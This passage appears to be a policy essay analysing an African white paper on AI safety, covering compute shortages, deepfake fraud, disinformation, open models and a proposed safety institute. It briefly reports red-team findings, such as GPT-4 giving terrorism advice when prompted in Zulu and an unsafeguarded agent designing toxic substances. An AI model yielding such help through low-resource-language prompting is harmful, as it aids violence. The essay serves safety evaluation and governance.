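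The white paper also cites 2024 research on how unreliable language models are at mathematics, a weakness the best models have since largely overcome. But better reasoning doesn't supply missing facts, such as the price of maize in a market where nobody has recorded prices.

One remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on local examples. Segun and colleagues think this makes a model more likely to be accurate in Africa and less likely to be biased. It is also much cheaper than building a new model. But somebody has to collect the examples, and Segun and colleagues warn that companies may favour the African languages that promise the most revenue. A clinic whose patients speak a language with few speakers could then see no benefit.

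They also hold that using AI for some predictions about people would be inadvisable even with local data. Their view of predictive policing fits Segun's objection to COMPAS. They seem to include credit scoring as well, but the argument is weaker there because a bank that gives up its model still has to decide whom to lend to, and loan officers have their own prejudices.

### The shortage of computing power

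Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train, run and test AI models. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but, according to Segun and colleagues, about 2% of its data centres and under 1% of its supercomputers. Qubit Hub reports in a more recent policy brief that Africa has under 1% of global computing resources and that about 90% of high-performance computing is under American and Chinese control.

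These figures measure different things, so they don't exactly confirm one another. A small building full of web servers in Lusaka and a huge campus of AI chips in Texas each count as one data centre, so Africa's share of the computing power that matters for AI is probably well below 2%.

The shortage of computing power matters more for building frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, than for adapting existing models. Segun and his colleagues argue in the white paper that even if African countries put all their computing power into building larger models, they would still lag behind North America, Europe and East Asia. That is convincing for frontier AI. But they also say the shortage effectively locks Africa out of "sovereign AI development", which is too strong if fine-tuning counts. A Ghanaian university that wants to adapt a freely available model to Twi needs far fewer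 chips than a company building a frontier model from scratch.

They also say that the shortage makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. In such a test, researchers typically send a model thousands of prompts and often use a second model to grade the answers. To test a model that a company keeps private, researchers mainly need permission and money, because the company's own machines produce the answers. They need chips to run a model that anyone can download, but they can rent those.

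Testing may therefore be limited more by money and access than by a shortage of local machines. Renting chips from abroad still creates the dependence on foreign suppliers that worries Segun, but much less is at stake when a laboratory rents them to test a chatbot in Hausa than when a government stores its tax records abroad.

The African Union and the roundtable participants both favour sharing computing power between countries. This makes sense because a machine that one university could not afford, or would leave idle half the time, can serve researchers in several countries. The host would need reliable electricity, and the governments paying for the machine would have to agree whose researchers use it first.

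## The risks he puts first and the five measures he proposes

A shared machine would let African researchers test AI models, but they would still have to decide which dangers to test for. Segun answers this most fully in the white paper on AI safety. He and his colleagues take three groups of risk from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a scientific review, then look for African cases of each and propose five measures. They don't rank the risks by likelihood or by the number of people affected. Disinformation seems to come first, because the measure with the most specific target deals with fake content and the manipulation of public opinion.

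### Misuse, malfunction and systemic harm

Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm, often with a system that works as its makers intended. Police in Uganda said that facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents. The police figure doesn't show how many of the suspects were protesters or how many the software misidentified. But the activists would have reason for their fear even if the software made no errors, because accurate cameras would make it easier to identify everyone at a rally.

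According to the white paper, fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money. For example, a caller can use a cloned voice to imitate the victim's brother and ask for cash for a hospital bill. The white paper gives no figures for victims or losses. It reports that Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, but that count isn't limited to attacks that used AI.

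The white paper gives better evidence of attempts to spread disinformation than of their effects. Around Ghana's presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts, and OpenAI banned its accounts. The white paper does not show that the comments changed any votes. Segun and colleagues also cite Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2020, when false beliefs led people to refuse treatment or attack health workers. Those outbreaks came before ChatGPT, so they show that rumours can be deadly without AI. AI presumably makes rumours easier to spread. Jonathan Shock, a University of Cape Town mathematician and co-author of the white paper, told the 2026 roundtable summarised by Digital Watch that one person can now design AI agents to run a disinformation campaign.

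Malfunction means that an AI system does harm because it doesn't work properly. For example, a diagnostic tool may have been trained on data from patients unlike those in the clinic, or the electricity may fail halfway through a scan. Segun and colleagues also worry about AI tutors, partly because of the outdated research on mathematics. They thought language models were unlikely to overcome such unreliability with their current design, but they were wrong about mathematics. Their concern about schools is still partly valid, because a tutor that explains algebra very well in English may explain it badly in Chichewa, and power cuts can still interrupt lessons.

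Systemic harm can come from the widespread use of AI even if every system works and nobody misuses it. Foreign companies have sent call-centre and office work to English-speaking African countries because labour there is plentiful. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers in the country, and the industry contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. If a chatbot can answer the same customers for less, the companies lose their reason to hire. The white paper's example is Zigi, a virtual assistant that the African telecoms group MTN introduced. Segun and colleagues say it has affected the number of call-centre staff, but they don't say by how much, and their source is a technology website. The economic argument is still convincing, and it has grown stronger as AI agents have improved.

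The argument about carbon emissions needs more revision. Segun and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that training a language model could emit up to 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, about as much as 62 cars emit in a year. That figure came from an automated search for a model design that used an unusually large amount of computing, and later research revised it sharply downwards. Their other figure, an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could add about 1.7 billion tonnes of emissions between 2025 and 2030, is a better guide. It is roughly six million times the 2019 estimate, so the number of models and how much they are used matter much more than one training run.

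The local environmental risks don't depend on either number. According to the white paper, a large data centre in a dry part of Kenya could compete with farmers for water, although closed-loop cooling may reduce the problem. The paper also describes the electronic waste that reaches the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, but doesn't specify how much of it comes from AI hardware. Only 11 African countries have national rules or policies on such waste. Adopting them in more countries would protect the people who take apart old machines, whether or not the machines had run AI.

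### How far "safety" should stretch

At the June 2025 seminar, Segun distinguished AI safety, which concerns whether a system behaves reliably and avoids unintended harm, from AI ethics, which concerns whether systems and the societies behind them are just. But he then counted labour exploitation, human rights and environmental damage as safety issues. According to the University of Cape Town, Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist there, asked whether ethics loses its critical force when it becomes part of safety.

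Her objection is strongest for jobs. A government that treats the loss of call-centre work as a safety risk will try to predict and soften it, but may never ask who should keep the money that automation saves, or whether the workers should have had a say. The objection matters less for voice-cloning fraud, because few people dispute that it is wrong.

Segun's co-authors share some of De Vries's concern. Scott Timcke said at the September 2025 webinar on the white paper that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some," as Research ICT Africa reported. He also called for AI governance that takes economic justice into account. Yet none of the white paper's five measures specifically addresses automation or electronic waste, which suggests that De Vries's concern has some merit.

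The white paper is broad but says little about the most extreme dangers. One heading mentions "loss of control", but the text below it is about drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might seize military AI. It doesn't examine whether a very capable system could escape its operators' control. It also leaves out biological weapons, although another speaker at the webinar, Darlington Akogo, described prompting an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances.

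Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, defended a similar emphasis at the 2026 roundtable. He said that some scientists should study rogue AI, but that the existential threats to Africa are the immediate ones to democracy, social harmony and human agency. An African government can do more about mobile money fraud than about how a Californian company trains its models. But an engineered disease could spread to Africa, and public health laboratories could prepare for one without any influence over that company.

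### Open models

Segun discusses biological weapons in *The Global Security Risks of Open-Source AI Models*, his post in the UN series edited by the disarmament office and reviewed by Ovink. He calls a model open-source if anyone can download, change and pass on its code or learned parameters. Once copies are circulating, the developer can't recall them or see what people do with them. Segun warns that malicious users could use such models for deepfakes, cyberattacks and weapons development. He suggests testing models against simulated attacks, auditing and licensing them, and restricting access to some that are especially vulnerable to abuse.

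His evidence doesn't show how much danger open models add. He cites an archive of more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists, but cautions that the extremists did not necessarily use open-source models. The white paper repeats the number without that caution in a passage on open-source tools. The post also lists GPT-3 and GPT-4 as open-source models, although OpenAI never released either for download.

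Restricting open models would also increase Africa's dependence on foreign suppliers, which Segun criticises. The white paper favours fine-tuning on local data, and open models let a university do this without asking a foreign company's permission. Segun recognises the need for a balance but gives no rule for striking it. One option is to base restrictions on how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. A model that helps to design dangerous proteins might justify checks on its users, but a Hausa speech recognition model probably would not, because it would mainly help a propagandist transcribe speech faster.

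### Rights and public education

The white paper's first measure is a human rights-based approach, in which policy starts from the rights of the people most exposed to harm and the state's duty to protect them. Governments would write legal safeguards, and affected communities would help decide how to design and use AI. Segun and colleagues don't work through an example, but their approach might require the Ugandan police to justify their camera system before buying it, get a judge's permission before searching for a particular person, and compensate anyone they wrongly arrest.

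But this relies on governments that the white paper gives good reason to distrust. In discussing surveillance, it notes that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. Independent courts and regulators would therefore matter more than the wording of a policy.

The white paper also proposes public education about AI through schools, universities, free online courses and civil society campaigns. The Global Center on AI Governance contributed questions to a national survey of 3,095 people in South Africa and found that around two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. The Center's own free online course attracted more than 1,000 registrants, five times as many as it had planned for, but an online course can't reach people without internet access.

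Education also has to fit the specific danger. Someone who hears a relative's cloned voice asking for money needs the habit of hanging up and calling the relative's usual number, but doesn't need to know anything about language models. General warnings about fakes could do harm if they teach people to dismiss genuine videos of police abuse.

### An institute, its money and its access to models

The most ambitious proposal is an African AI safety institute. It would test locally developed models, study risks, advise governments and regulators, and represent African priorities abroad. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Segun and colleagues don't name a host country, legal form or budget for the institute, and they don't propose giving it power to block unsafe systems.

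A few months earlier, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) had proposed a different design in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. The Africa AI Council, initiated by the 40-country alliance Smart Africa, would first assemble a temporary working group of existing experts to advise it and speak for it internationally. A permanent regional task force would then check models against safety standards and help countries build their own units. Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu later signed the white paper too, so they presumably don't see the two plans as incompatible.

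The working group could start much sooner than a new institute. But the Council's main purpose is to help African economies use AI, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation. Safety experts on the Council might struggle to oppose a project the other members wanted. An institute with its own budget would be freer to object, as long as the money didn't come from the companies it tested.

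The white paper proposes funding and investment from the private sector and non-profit organisations. Company money would create that conflict of interest, and foreign donors can change their priorities. African governments could pay instead. If an institute cost $10 million a year and the African Union's 55 members split the cost equally, each would pay about $182,000. Getting all of them to pay every year would be the harder task.

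An institute could test released frontier models by paying to use them. Wiaterek and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. An African institute could look for the same failure in newer models without special permission, but it would need the company's consent to test a model before its release or with its safeguards removed. At the 2026 roundtable, Thigo suggested that governments use the companies' interest in African markets to put safety benchmarks and audits into procurement. Several governments buying together might get better terms than a single health ministry, which has little bargaining power.

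Another route is through Kenya, which belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and is its only African member, according to the white paper. Thigo has represented Kenya there. Wiaterek and colleagues overlook Kenya's seat when they write of Africa's exclusion from the network's discussions. But the seat is less useful without an institute to do the testing. Segun noted at the June 2025 seminar that Kenya had no institute of its own, and participants in the February 2026 roundtable were still calling for African institutes.

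The nearest thing so far is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) reports that the University of Cape Town and Segun's employer launched it on 28 September 2025, and *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (AI4D, 2025) describes it as a multidisciplinary laboratory. Shock and Rachel Adams lead the hub, which offers teaching and training and is working with community organisations to build registers of the harm that AI does to women and girls. These registers are useful because, as Chinasa Okolo told the roundtable, searching AI incident databases for "Africa" leads to entries on African Americans.

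But the hub is a grant-funded university project with no authority from African governments, and the Center does not mention tests of frontier models when describing its current work. The university's African Compute Initiative, which Shock announced at the roundtable, could help by sharing chips with researchers at other African universities.

### Early warning in 25 languages

Segun and colleagues also want a system that detects deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time across social media, messaging and radio. It would alert journalists, community peacebuilders and the authorities. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test examples, in at least 25 African languages would measure how well it works in each. For example, Oromo speakers might label thousands of posts as dangerous or harmless, and researchers would then count the dangerous posts the system missed and the harmless ones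 it flagged.

Even a low rate of false positives would create a lot of work. Suppose that Oromo speakers publish a million posts a day, of which 100 incite violence. A system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. People would have to check them all, and someone would have to pay for that work in every language. The benchmarks are probably the best place to start, since they are useful even if nobody builds the full system. Companies and regulators could use similar tests to find out whether existing moderation software works in Oromo.

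The University of Cape Town's account of the seminar raises the question of how to build detection systems without reinforcing surveillance. A tool that finds calls for violence can usually find calls for a demonstration too if someone changes its list of targets. The white paper doesn't say who would control that list or whether the system would read private messages. Limiting the system to public posts and sending warnings to independent fact-checkers before the police would reduce the danger, but it would miss rumours in private groups.

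The African Union has since moved towards a related use of AI. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers asked the Union's commission to add AI tools to its existing conflict early warning system to collect data, map risks and make predictions. They mentioned ethical governance and limited capacity, but Dersso and Habu (2026) argue in *From Optimism to AI Realism* that the Council needs a fuller human rights framework to deal with facial recognition, biometric surveillance and other tools of digital authoritarianism.

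### A forum in place of enforcement

Four of the five measures in the white paper match those Segun presented at the seminar in June. His fifth measure in June was enforcement, so that governments would carry out their policies as well as write them. In August, the white paper replaced it with an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. His 24 co-authors may have wanted the change, or it may have been made because the Continental AI Strategy already provided for an annual conference.

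The forum would bring the Union's member states together with researchers, companies and security agencies. It would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate jointly with technology companies. Negotiating jointly is its most promising task, because it could secure the access to models that an African institute would need.

But a forum can't fine a company. According to the white paper, weak enforcement of data protection laws leaves room for predatory lending. A regulator that stopped one abusive loan app would help borrowers sooner than a model law that their parliament might adopt in five years. The forum could restore some of the lost emphasis on enforcement by listing the cases each country's regulators had brought in its yearly report.

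The African Union appears not to have held a conference devoted to AI safety by early December 2026. Its *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration* describes a general policy dialogue on AI that it held in Addis Ababa in 2025, with participants from over 40 countries. The Union has made more progress with expert advice. Its advisory group on AI, peace, security and governance has a renewable four-year term and reports every six months, according to its *AU Advisory Group on AI*.

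In April 2026 the African Union Peace and Security Council welcomed the group's progress on a policy brief, but asked for faster work on a comprehensive study and a common African position. It also told the Union's commission to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI and to speed up a fund for AI. The fund is meant for infrastructure and startups, so it may not cover safety testing. allAfrica (2026) reported that AI governance was one of four priorities at a November meeting of African Union and European Union security officials, alongside terrorism, maritime security and the role of women in peace and security.
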